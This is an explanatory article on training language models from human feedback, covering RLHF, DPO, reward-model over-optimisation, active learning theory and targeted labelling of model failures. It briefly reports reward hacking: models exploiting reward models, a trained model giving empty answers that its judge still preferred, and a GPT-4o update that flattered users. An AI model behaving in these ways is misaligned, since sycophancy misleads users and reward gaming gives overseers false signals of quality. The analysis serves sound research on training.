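# Training AI models on human corrections of their own failures

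## How human feedback trains a model, and where its failures come in

Training on human feedback means adjusting an AI model according to people's judgments of what it produces. Developers apply it to language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, after those models have learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. People label a model's outputs by marking an answer right or wrong, picking the better of two answers, or rewriting an answer. Their time costs money, so developers must choose which outputs they review.

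Suppose an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its team can pay for 100 labels. In generic labelling, the team picks 100 answers at random and can expect about 10 of them to be errors. In targeted labelling, it picks the answers the model is most likely to have got wrong. If the team can find all 100 errors this way, without first checking all 1,000 answers, it gets ten times as many labelled errors. Whether this also produces a better assistant depends on how training uses the labels.

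### From demonstrations to comparisons

The simplest method is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes each successive word of those answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that good answers are expensive to write and that there is rarely one correct response for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. Annotators also usually write demonstrations without seeing what the model would have answered, so they may spend as much effort on questions it already handles as on those it gets wrong.

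In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses instead of writing their own, which is usually much easier. The standard method dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and starts with a model already trained on demonstrations.

1. The model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator prefers the second.
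3. The developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, a score for the answer.
4. The original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.
5. The team collects comparisons on the newly trained model's answers and goes round again.

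Step 3 normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

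To limit how much the model changes in step 4, the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old model's.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the model that best trades score against penalty gives each answer its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete. DPO can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model itself to predict the annotators' choices. For a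 preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each step widens A's advantage over B, relative to where the two answers began.

RLHF and DPO are now one part of what developers do after initial training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Where such a check exists, developers don't need to pay a person to judge the output.

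### Why old labels go stale

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and step 4 optimises the model heavily against that approximation. Past some point, outputs get worse by human judgment even as their reward-model scores rise, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model still gets high reward-model scores on new examples, but those scores no longer reliably reflect human judgment.

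*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of how far a model can be trained against a reward model before its answers get worse. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human labellers. Its scores were treated as the truth, and smaller reward models were trained on its choices. As a model was trained against one of these smaller reward models, its true score rose and then fell. The score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. In the paper's illustration, a reward model trained on comparisons where the longer answer was always better will keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

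More labels postpone the fall, but it takes many more to postpone it much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41%. Their proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about how good the answers are, so it leaves open whether well-chosen comparisons could do better.

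The other remedy is to collect fresh labels. Training makes the model's answers less and less like the ones the annotators compared, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Step 5 addresses this by collecting on-policy data, meaning data made from the current model's own outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop four times, again with a stand-in labeller. After one round, a model that had moved far enough from its starting point fell to negative true scores, but after four rounds, scores at similar distances stayed positive. Keeping every round's comparisons worked better than keeping only the latest. Gains flattened after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures because the models were very small by current standards (the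 one being trained had 410 million parameters).

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits a curve of the same form to DPO and its relatives. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that other models wrote. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner restricted to the starting model's outputs needs a number of comparisons proportional to the inverse square of the allowed error. It also proves that on-policy DPO, which trains on new outputs from the current model, can reach the same error with far fewer comparisons if its batches are large enough. The drawback is that someone has to judge those outputs throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes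 a common compromise of generating one batch from the current model before training starts or resumes and mixing it with older data.

In experiments, on-policy data helps less reliably than the theory suggests. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either a static dataset or the model's own answers, with the same automatic judge labeling both. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on a standard benchmark from its own answers and 3.1 from the static set. Zephyr, which started out much weaker, gained 5.6 from its own answers and 12.7 from the static set. Phi-2, weaker still, got slightly worse when trained on its own answers. After one round of training on static data, however, Zephyr improved far more from its own answers than from the static set. The paper's explanation is that a model needs varied examples early on and high-quality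 ones later.

On-policy data and targeted labels are easy to confuse because a failure of the current model is on-policy by definition. Wolf and colleagues labelled new model outputs without looking for failures, so their result supports collecting fresh labels but doesn't show which outputs to label.

### What a label can contain

Feedback also varies in how much it conveys about a mistake. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small programming example. The task is to add up every other element of a list, starting with the first. The model's program adds up all of them, so for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 it returns 15 instead of 9.

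A verdict only rates or ranks outputs. Marking this program "wrong" rules it out but doesn't show which of the countless other programs to write. A comparison is also a verdict, and it can mislead. If an annotator compares this program with one that adds the second and fourth elements and returns 6, they may well prefer that one because it at least skips elements. Training then favours a program that is also wrong. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown. Comparisons remain popular because, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers assume that people find them easier than absolute scores.

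A correction supplies what the model should have produced, either in whole or at the faulty step. In this example, the correction is a program that takes the list in steps of two before adding. The model can imitate that directly, but the correction doesn't explain the change. Some feedback is only a partial correction. For example, one of the messages that *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tests on a wrong mathematical solution states that the solution is incorrect and that the true answer is 7/25, but doesn't give the steps to reach it.

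A written critique explains what is wrong with an output, for example that a program sums every element of a list instead of every other one, and that slicing the list in steps of two would fix it. Training a model to imitate critiques would teach it to write critiques rather than programs, so Chen and colleagues had a second model rewrite each failed program according to a person's critique. They kept the rewrites that passed the tests and trained the original model on them. The trained model solved 36% of a set of basic programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 22% after training on the dataset's reference solutions. People critiqued only failed programs, and the experiment did not include a comparison with critiques of randomly chosen programs, so the gain is stronger evidence for using written critiques than for targeting failures.

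A bare verdict can leave out important information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. When these models chose correctly, their critiques were flawed 20–30% of the time, because a model with two options can be right for a bad reason. Rewarding agreement with human critiques as well as correct choices produced better reward models. Fuller feedback also helps when a model is only revising an answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), revisions addressed the user's complaint most often when the model saw the full complaint, though vaguer signals still helped.

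However, richer feedback does not suit every failure. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote critiques of model answers and another edited the answers based on those critiques. The team excluded the worst answers, those that most annotators had rated "not helpful", from editing because they would have needed rewriting from scratch.

### Two things called failure

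"The model's failure" can mean that the language model produced a bad output or that the reward model gave a bad output a high score. These failures need different labels.

Suppose the reward model scores 80 of the assistant's 100 wrong answers low and 20 high. Labeling the 80 as wrong adds little information, because it mostly confirms what the reward model already predicts. The assistant still lacks better answers to those questions. Corrections provide them, but further training against the existing reward model might also produce them without new labels. For the other 20, further training does harm, because it makes those wrong answers more common. Fixing the reward model requires labeling these answers as wrong or correcting them, since a correction can be paired with the original answer to form a comparison.

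The reward model may also give low scores to some correct answers among the 900. Training will steer the assistant away from them, and a team that looks only for wrong answers will never notice. Targeted labelling therefore has to include outputs chosen by how likely the reward model is to misjudge them, and these can be quite different from the outputs chosen by looking for wrong answers.

A bad output with a good score can reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse almost anything a user said. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with admiration. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, the training run had looked good on the company's metrics. A search for low-scoring outputs would probably not have found this failure.

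### The claim, strong and modest

The strong version of the argument for targeted labelling is that labels on failures always improve a model more than the same number of labels on randomly chosen outputs. A more modest version is that they do so under specific conditions. Plausible conditions are that the label suits the kind of failure, the model is already good enough to learn from its own outputs, annotators can judge the hard cases reliably, and finding failures does not use up the budget.

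The results for Zephyr and Phi-2 cast doubt on the word "always", although Sun and colleagues compared a model's own answers with a static dataset, not its failures with a random sample of its answers. One sound experiment in which random labels win would disprove the strong form. The modest form takes more work to test, because each condition needs an experiment that varies it while keeping the number of labels fixed.

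## The mathematical argument for labelling errors

### How far one label moves a model

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would make a label more probable. In a reward model, the size of the change depends on how badly the model predicted the label.

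Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model gave that choice a probability of p. Fitting the model means minimising −log p. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the derivative of −log p with respect to the score gap r(A) − r(B) is −(1 − p), so the label pushes r(A) up relative to r(B) with a weight of 1 − p. If the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.05. If it gave the other answer a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.95, which is 19 times as large.

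Many other classifiers also use the weight 1 − p. Liu and colleagues point out that when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. Logistic regression is a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, so a model that predicts whether a single answer is right gets the same weight. But the reward model's full update multiplies this weight by the feature difference, so two nearly identical answers produce a small update no matter how wrong the prediction was.

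In DPO, the log-ratios β log(π/π₀) act as the scores of what Lambert calls an implicit reward model. Differentiating the DPO loss gives

−β (1 − p) [ ∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B) ]

where ∇ stands for the gradient and p is the probability that the implicit reward model gives to the annotator's choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, describes this weight as a measure of how incorrectly the implicit reward model orders the two answers. That differs from how likely the language model is to write the bad answer. When training starts, π equals π₀, every implicit score is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the language model strongly favoured the rejected answer. The weights only separate as training proceeds.

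A large update isn't necessarily a useful one. Suppose a reward model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 similar comparisons, and that this figure is accurate, so annotators agree 95 times and disagree 5 times. The agreements push the scores apart with a total weight of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the disagreements push them back together with 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These cancel, so the model keeps its correct estimate. If a team labelled only the five disagreements, training would move the model away from that estimate. Annotators' mistakes also get the large weight, so one wrong label on a pair the model had right offsets 19 correct ones.

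### What a verdict can tell

Information theory measures how surprising an outcome is in bits. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. If an output is 95% likely to be right, the verdict "wrong" carries 4.3 bits and the verdict "right" carries 0.07. Nobody knows beforehand which one the annotator will give, so a team choosing what to label has to go by the average, known as the entropy:

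H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the model is right half the time. It is 0.29 bits when the model is right either 95% or 5% of the time, because a near-certain failure is as predictable as a near-certain success. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the formula to reinforcement learning and gives 0.54 bits per attempt for a task that a model passes one time in eight.

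For the assistant that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a verdict on a random answer carries 0.47 bits of information. If the team can narrow its search to a pool in which half the answers are wrong, each verdict carries 1 bit. Errors are five times as common in that pool, but each verdict carries only about twice as much information. If the team could pick out all 100 errors with certainty, marking them "wrong" would tell it nothing, because it would already know they were wrong. The labels could still change the model, which may not have that information. But the more reliably a team can find failures, the more the value of labelling them has to come from something other than the verdict.

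### What a correction adds

Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely candidate answers and only one is right. The verdict "wrong" rules out one candidate and carries log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. The right answer carries log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, nearly 7,000 times as much. A model that tried candidates one by one would need about 500 verdicts on average to find the answer. A comparison carries at most 1 bit, so even if each one split the remaining candidates in half, it would take ten to match one correction.

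The example overstates the advantage of corrections, because real models do not usually spread their probability evenly. If a model puts 90% on the answer it gave and divides the rest among the other 999, learning that the answer is wrong provides 3.3 bits of information, and learning the right answer adds another 10. If only two answers were ever plausible, rejecting one identifies the other, so a correction adds nothing. Trial and error also works better when several answers are acceptable. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates would do, about ten verdicts are enough to find one. Corrections should therefore add most on tasks with many possible wrong answers and few right ones, such as long proofs, and least on yes-or-no questions.

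These calculations concern a single question. Ten bits of information about one answer improve other answers only if the errors have something in common, which entropy does not measure.

### Searching for a threshold

In a textbook case from active learning, the study of how a learner should choose its examples, the errors have much in common. Every input is a number between 0 and 1. The correct label is "no" below some unknown threshold and "yes" above it, and the learner must find the threshold to within 0.001.

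When examples are chosen at random, the threshold lies somewhere between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". After n labels that gap is roughly 1/n wide, so narrowing it to 1/1,000 takes about 1,000 labels. A learner that chooses its own examples can use binary search, asking about the midpoint and discarding half the range each time, so ten labels narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. To reach an error of ε, the number of labels grows as log(1/ε) with binary search and as 1/ε with random examples (Price and Zhou, 2023, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*). For an error of one in a million, binary search needs about 20 labels and random examples about a million.

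Binary search labels the point where a guess has an even chance of being wrong, rather than targeting errors, so about half of its ten labels contradict the guess and each one provides one full bit of information. Random labels mostly fall where the learner can already predict the answer. Once the gap has shrunk to 0.01, this is true of 99 out of 100 random labels.

The saving also depends on each label determining the labels of many other inputs. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, describe a case where this fails. One of n points has a different label from the rest, and it could be any of them. Labelling an ordinary point rules out only that point, so finding the exception can take about n queries. If a model gets one question in 1,000 wrong for reasons unrelated to anything else it does, its developers have to search for the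 error in the same way.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that the star number separates the two cases when labels are free of error. This is roughly the largest number of points such that, for each point, some candidate model differs from a baseline there but at none of the others. Choosing examples can give the logarithmic saving if the star number is finite, but if it is infinite, the worst case needs about as many labels as random selection. The star number is finite for thresholds but already infinite for a straight-line boundary in two dimensions. Wang and Dughmi show that the logarithmic rate returns for the two-dimensional boundary if the learner can invent its own inputs instead of choosing from a given pool. Writing prompts to probe a suspected weakness therefore gives a team an option it lacks when reviewing logged conversations, although invented inputs can be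 unnatural and hard for people to judge.

### Noisy labels and imperfect models

Binary search needs every label to be correct. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, ten labels are all correct only 35% of the time. A wrong first label sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and later labels can't correct the mistake. Price and Zhou avoid this by lowering a candidate's weight by about 1% each time a label contradicts it, rather than discarding it. They also spread the queries over many informative points so that a few badly placed errors can't ruin the search.

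A harder limit applies when no available model is perfect, because the labels are noisy or the models are too simple. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) proves that getting within ε of the lowest achievable error rate, η, can require on the order of dη²/ε² chosen labels, where d measures how flexible the class of models is. The corresponding bound for random labels is dη/ε². With d = 10, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, this gives 1,000 chosen labels or 10,000 random ones. This tenfold saving is large, but it no longer grows as the target gets stricter, because halving ε quadruples both numbers.

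*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* proves that learners can get this saving in general, which had long been unclear. For every class of models, choosing which examples to label reduces the leading term in the number of labels needed to a fraction of its value under random labelling, and that fraction is proportional to η. This is the closest theoretical support for the "always" in the strong claim about targeted labelling. However, the result applies to yes-or-no classification with the best possible selection method, which is not "label the failures". The saving also shrinks as labels get noisier. If even the best reward model would disagree with a quarter of annotators' choices, choosing examples reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about four.

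### Which comparisons to ask for

In the Bradley–Terry model, people's preference between two answers is hardest to predict when the answers have nearly equal rewards. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses this observation to select which pairs to label. Its learner has a fixed collection of answer pairs and must work out which answer people prefer in every pair, using as few labels as possible.

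Earlier methods typically chose the pair whose reward gap had the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun object that width alone can mislead. If the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, the first answer is better throughout the interval, and more labels won't change the prediction. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could be better. Their simpler algorithm subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the uncertainty and picks the pair with the largest result. That gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it chooses the second.

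The paper considers a case with d unrelated kinds of pair, where one kind has a small reward gap of ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of labels grows as d/ε² when the learner chooses by width alone, and as d + 1/ε² with the new rule. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200. A second algorithm has the first guarantee for this problem that depends on the actual gaps in the collection rather than on the worst possible collection. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the guarantee's main term by more than a constant factor. That factor is about 3 if the largest reward gap is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

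The guarantee holds only if the logistic model describes annotators correctly, and it treats every pair as equally important. When the gap between two answers is 0.1, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time, so the method may use most of its labels on pairs where a mistake would barely matter. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a reward model trained this way improves the language model.

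Lopsided pairs cause a different problem, which is that they make improvements hard to detect. If one answer's reward is 6 points above its opponent's, people prefer it 99.75% of the time. Improving it by another point raises that to 99.91%, and detecting a change of 0.16 percentage points would take a huge number of comparisons. Against an equal opponent, the same improvement moves the preference rate from 50% to 73%. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is why every earlier guarantee for RLHF with fresh comparisons required a number of labels that grew exponentially with the range of rewards, R. The paper's algorithm keeps the contests close by regularly replacing the opponent with an improved version of the model, and its label requirement grows only as R⁷. At R = 10, however, R⁷ is ten million while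 exp(R) is about 22,000, and the new bound is smaller only when R exceeds about 21. The mechanism is more useful than the formula, and it also applies to failures. If the reward model already ranks a person's correction far above the original failure, comparing the two teaches the reward model almost nothing, though the language model can still learn by imitating the correction.

### Ignorance, noise and confident errors

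A reward model can give two answers even odds because it hasn't learned which one people prefer, or because people really are split. Labels help in the first case only. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two by considering all the parameter settings that fit the labels so far. They choose the example x with the highest mutual information between its label y and the parameters θ:

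I = H[ y | x ] − average over θ of H[ y | x, θ ]

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the entropy that would remain if the right parameters were known. If half the plausible parameter settings give answer A a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the first term is 1 bit. The prediction from each setting has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the label gives an expected 0.71 bits of information about the parameters. If every setting gives A a probability of exactly 0.5, both terms are 1 bit and the label gives no information about the parameters. Houlsby and colleagues note that selecting by entropy alone can lead a learner to query the noisiest examples repeatedly.

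Careless annotation produces the same kind of noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator's attention as a coefficient β, which sets how strongly the reward gap between two answers affects their choice. An annotator with β = 0 and no bias towards either side picks at random, so their labels have the maximum entropy of 1 bit and contain no information about reward. At low attention, the information grows with β², so halving β cuts it to about a quarter. A 50–50 split among annotators therefore isn't enough to tell whether two answers are equally good or nobody read them properly.

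In targeted labelling, a learner that selects examples by its own uncertainty will miss its confident errors, which produce the largest updates once someone labels them. If every plausible setting of the parameters puts probability 0.95 on the wrong answer, the mutual information is zero because the predictions all agree, and the entropy is only 0.29 bits.

Price and Zhou give a small example with eight points and three candidate models. The true labels are 0000 1111.

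| Candidate | Starting weight | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.9 | 1111 1111 |
| h₂ | just under 0.1 | 1111 0000 |
| h₃ | 0.000001 | 0000 1110 |

The best candidate is h₃, which gets only the last point wrong. But almost all the weight is on h₁ and h₂, which disagree only about the last four points, so a sensible learner queries those. Their labels favour h₁, but the learner does not examine the first four points, where h₁ and h₂ are both wrong. In this example the learner eventually recovers, because h₂ keeps losing weight until the disagreement between h₁ and h₃ affects which points are queried. With a 1% penalty per wrong prediction, the weight of h₂ takes about 1,500 queries to fall to that of h₃, whereas the first point chosen at random would have an even chance of exposing the error in h₁. If h₃ had not been among the candidates, querying by disagreement would never have led the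 learner to the first four points.

Finding confident errors efficiently therefore requires evidence from outside the model, such as a user's complaint, a failed test or a random audit. Audits are slow when such errors are rare. If 2% of a model's confident answers are wrong, a team has to check about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding an error. Complaints and failed tests can be much more informative. Suppose half the answers that users complain about are wrong, although the model gives each one a 95% chance of being right. The average verdict then carries 2.2 bits of surprise, measured against the model's probabilities. One bit comes from the team's uncertainty about the verdict, and the other 1.2 come from the model's overconfidence.

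### Correcting for a biased sample

A model trained on selectively labelled answers learns from an unrepresentative sample of its own outputs. Suppose a filter flags 200 of an assistant's 1,000 answers, and 80 of the flagged answers and 20 of the others are wrong. The team labels half of the flagged answers and a tenth of the rest, chosen at random within each group. On average, 42 of the 180 labelled answers are wrong. A reward model trained on them would learn from a sample with a 23% error rate, when the true rate is 10%.

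Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Here, each flagged answer counts twice and each unflagged answer ten times. The 40 flagged errors then count as 80 and the 2 unflagged errors as 20, for a total of 100 errors in a weighted total of 1,000 answers. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a learner using such weights converges on the best available model, provided that every example has at least a minimum chance of selection. Several earlier active-learning methods could miss the best model even with unlimited labels when no candidate model fitted the data perfectly.

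If the team had never looked at unflagged answers, no weighting could have recovered the 20 errors among them. Very small selection probabilities also cause trouble, because a mislabelled answer selected with a 1% chance counts a hundred times. Under the general guarantee, a learner with a minimum probability of 0.1 could need up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary training. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore set each probability according to how much the remaining candidates disagree, and prove that this version is never much worse than labelling everything.

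*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that an exact correction is possible only because the algorithm's selection probabilities are known. For user complaints, these probabilities are unknown. Some people report every mistake and others none, so a team that trains on complaints can only estimate the weights or mix in a random sample.

Importance weighting also removes the extra emphasis on errors, so the weighted gradient is the same on average as it would be if the labelled outputs were chosen at random from the same set. Any remaining benefit of targeting comes from a less noisy estimate of that gradient for the same number of labels. This weakens the simplest interpretation of the 0.95-to-0.05 comparison, that labels on errors are better because they produce larger updates. The bias from targeting matters most when the model has to trade one kind of error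 against another. It does less harm when one model can get every case right, since correcting some answers then need not make others worse.

### When every attempt fails

Verdicts on failures can also be uninformative when a model learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and gives each a reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each, and makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that prompt.

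*I-SDPO* (2026) gives the chance that all K attempts at a task fail as (1 − p)^K, where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. With 16 attempts, the chance that all fail is about 3% at a success rate of 20%, 19% at 10%, and 85% at 1%. At a 1% success rate, 69 attempts give only a 50% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Such low rates are common on long tasks, since a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 90-step task only about 1% of the time.

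Average accuracy can hide the problem. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on half its prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, about 85% of its groups are all correct or all incorrect, so they produce no gradient from the reward. Yet its overall success rate is 50%, which looks ideal for learning.

These prompts can remain unsolved for much of training. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run with 64,000 prompts and eight attempts per prompt at each step left many prompts without a correct attempt for long stretches, especially with a weaker model. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains that the model can then improve on them only indirectly, by learning from easier prompts nearby. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model may even get worse on them, because the penalty for moving away from the old model still applies when the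 reward provides no signal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and a model's relative performance. This is weak evidence of harm, since a worse model would fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

Scoring individual steps does not necessarily help. Some methods score a step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. If every continuation fails, every step gets the same score, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows that the signal vanishes again.

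A model can learn from a human correction before it has succeeded on its own. Suppose a prompt has one right answer, which the model writes with probability p. Reinforcement learning maximizes p, whose gradient is p times the gradient of log p. Training on the correction maximizes log p directly. At a success rate of 1%, the correction's gradient is therefore 100 times as large as the average gradient from one sampled attempt. Every correction provides this gradient, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample a success first.

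Part of an answer can be enough to help a model learn from problems it otherwise fails. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) studied hard problems, of which ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Its method gives the model the start of a reference solution and has it write the rest. Longer openings nearly always raised the success rate, and a substantial fraction of the previously unsolved problems began to produce a learning signal. The training updates came only from the part the model wrote, and the model had no help in the final tests. The reference solutions came with the problems, so the result supports the value of supplying the missing content, whoever writes it.

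## Experiments in which a model stands in for the human labeller

To test whether labelling a model's failures works better than labelling randomly chosen outputs, researchers have to label equal numbers of outputs both ways, train a model on each set and compare the two. They need to do this at several dataset sizes, because a method that wins with 1,000 labels can lose with 100,000, and repeat it at each size, because two training runs on the same data can give different results. Few groups can pay people for that many labels, so most use a stand-in labeller, either a stronger model or a trained reward model, as Gao and colleagues did in their study of over-optimisation.

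Human labellers get tired, skim long answers and disagree with one another. Experiments that use a model as the labeller leave out nearly all of this; for example, the model's labels don't get worse after thousands of outputs. This probably makes targeted labelling look more effective than it would be with people, because targeting selects outputs that fooled a model, and some of those will fool people too. Only experiments with human annotators can show how much of the gain would remain.

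The model that replaces the human labeller often also judges the final result, which can hide a serious failure. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on the preferences of a reward model built to judge safety. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model still preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time.

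### Convincing wrong answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) came closest to labelling known failures. The OpenAI team wanted a reward model that checks mathematical solutions line by line. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a hard public benchmark. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

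For most of those solutions, the team chose the ones that its current reward model scored highest among those with a wrong final answer, and called them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Every problem came with a known final answer, so a program could tell which solutions had gone wrong somewhere. A solution's score is the model's probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08.

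When a person marks an obvious error negative, the reward model changes little because it already rates that step low. The same label produces a large update in a convincing wrong solution, where the model has rated the bad step highly. The label also shows where the first mistake is, while the program can show only that the solution contains one. If ten steps are equally suspect, locating the first mistake provides about 3.3 bits of information, so a label can be informative even when the team already knows that the output is a failure.

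About 95% of PRM800K came from ten rounds of this selection, and the team retrained the reward model after each round. Only 13% of the solutions in those rounds reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct because bad solutions usually start well. A reward model trained only on whether whole solutions are right would have had mostly failures to learn from, and the team considered PRM800K alone too lopsided to train one. The team also screened labellers, who had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. It gave them hidden test questions throughout the work and removed those whose quality slipped too far.

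Labelling a random set of the same size for comparison would have cost too much, so the evidence that selection helped comes from a simulation in which the large reward model trained on PRM800K replaced the human labellers. The models that learned from its labels were much smaller, built on base models trained with roughly 200 times less computing power than GPT-4. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team filled 80% of each training set with the wrong solutions scored as most convincing, and 20% with the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong, to keep the set from containing too high a share of wrong solutions.

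Lightman and colleagues tested each small reward model by having it pick the best of 500 solutions to every test problem. From the slopes of lines fitted to the results, they estimate that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient, so 1,000 selected solutions should train a reward model about as well as roughly 2,600 random ones. This estimate applies to the 80/20 mixture, not to failures alone. The team deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions untrained, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better reward model would have led to better solutions from that model.

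The advantage shrank slightly at the largest size, 200 solutions per problem, where the reward model fell a little short of the trend. The team's best explanation is that the selected set lost variety because it included a fifth of the 1,000 solutions available.

The team also tried retraining the selector during the simulation on all the labels collected so far, which should have kept it choosing examples of current mistakes. The process became unstable for reasons the team could not identify, and the final reward models were no better. The instability may be partly due to the skewed sample a selector gets when it learns from examples it chose itself. The result raises doubts about the similar retraining loop used to collect PRM800K's human labels. The team still expected some form of retraining to help, but said it had no concrete evidence.

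### Doubt in place of an answer key

Most tasks don't come with an answer key. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's own uncertainty instead. Its method, ActPRM, also labels mathematical solutions step by step. It adds many small output layers, or heads, to one shared model, and each head estimates the probability that a step is correct. Because the heads start from different random values, they tend to disagree when the training data doesn't make clear whether a step is correct.

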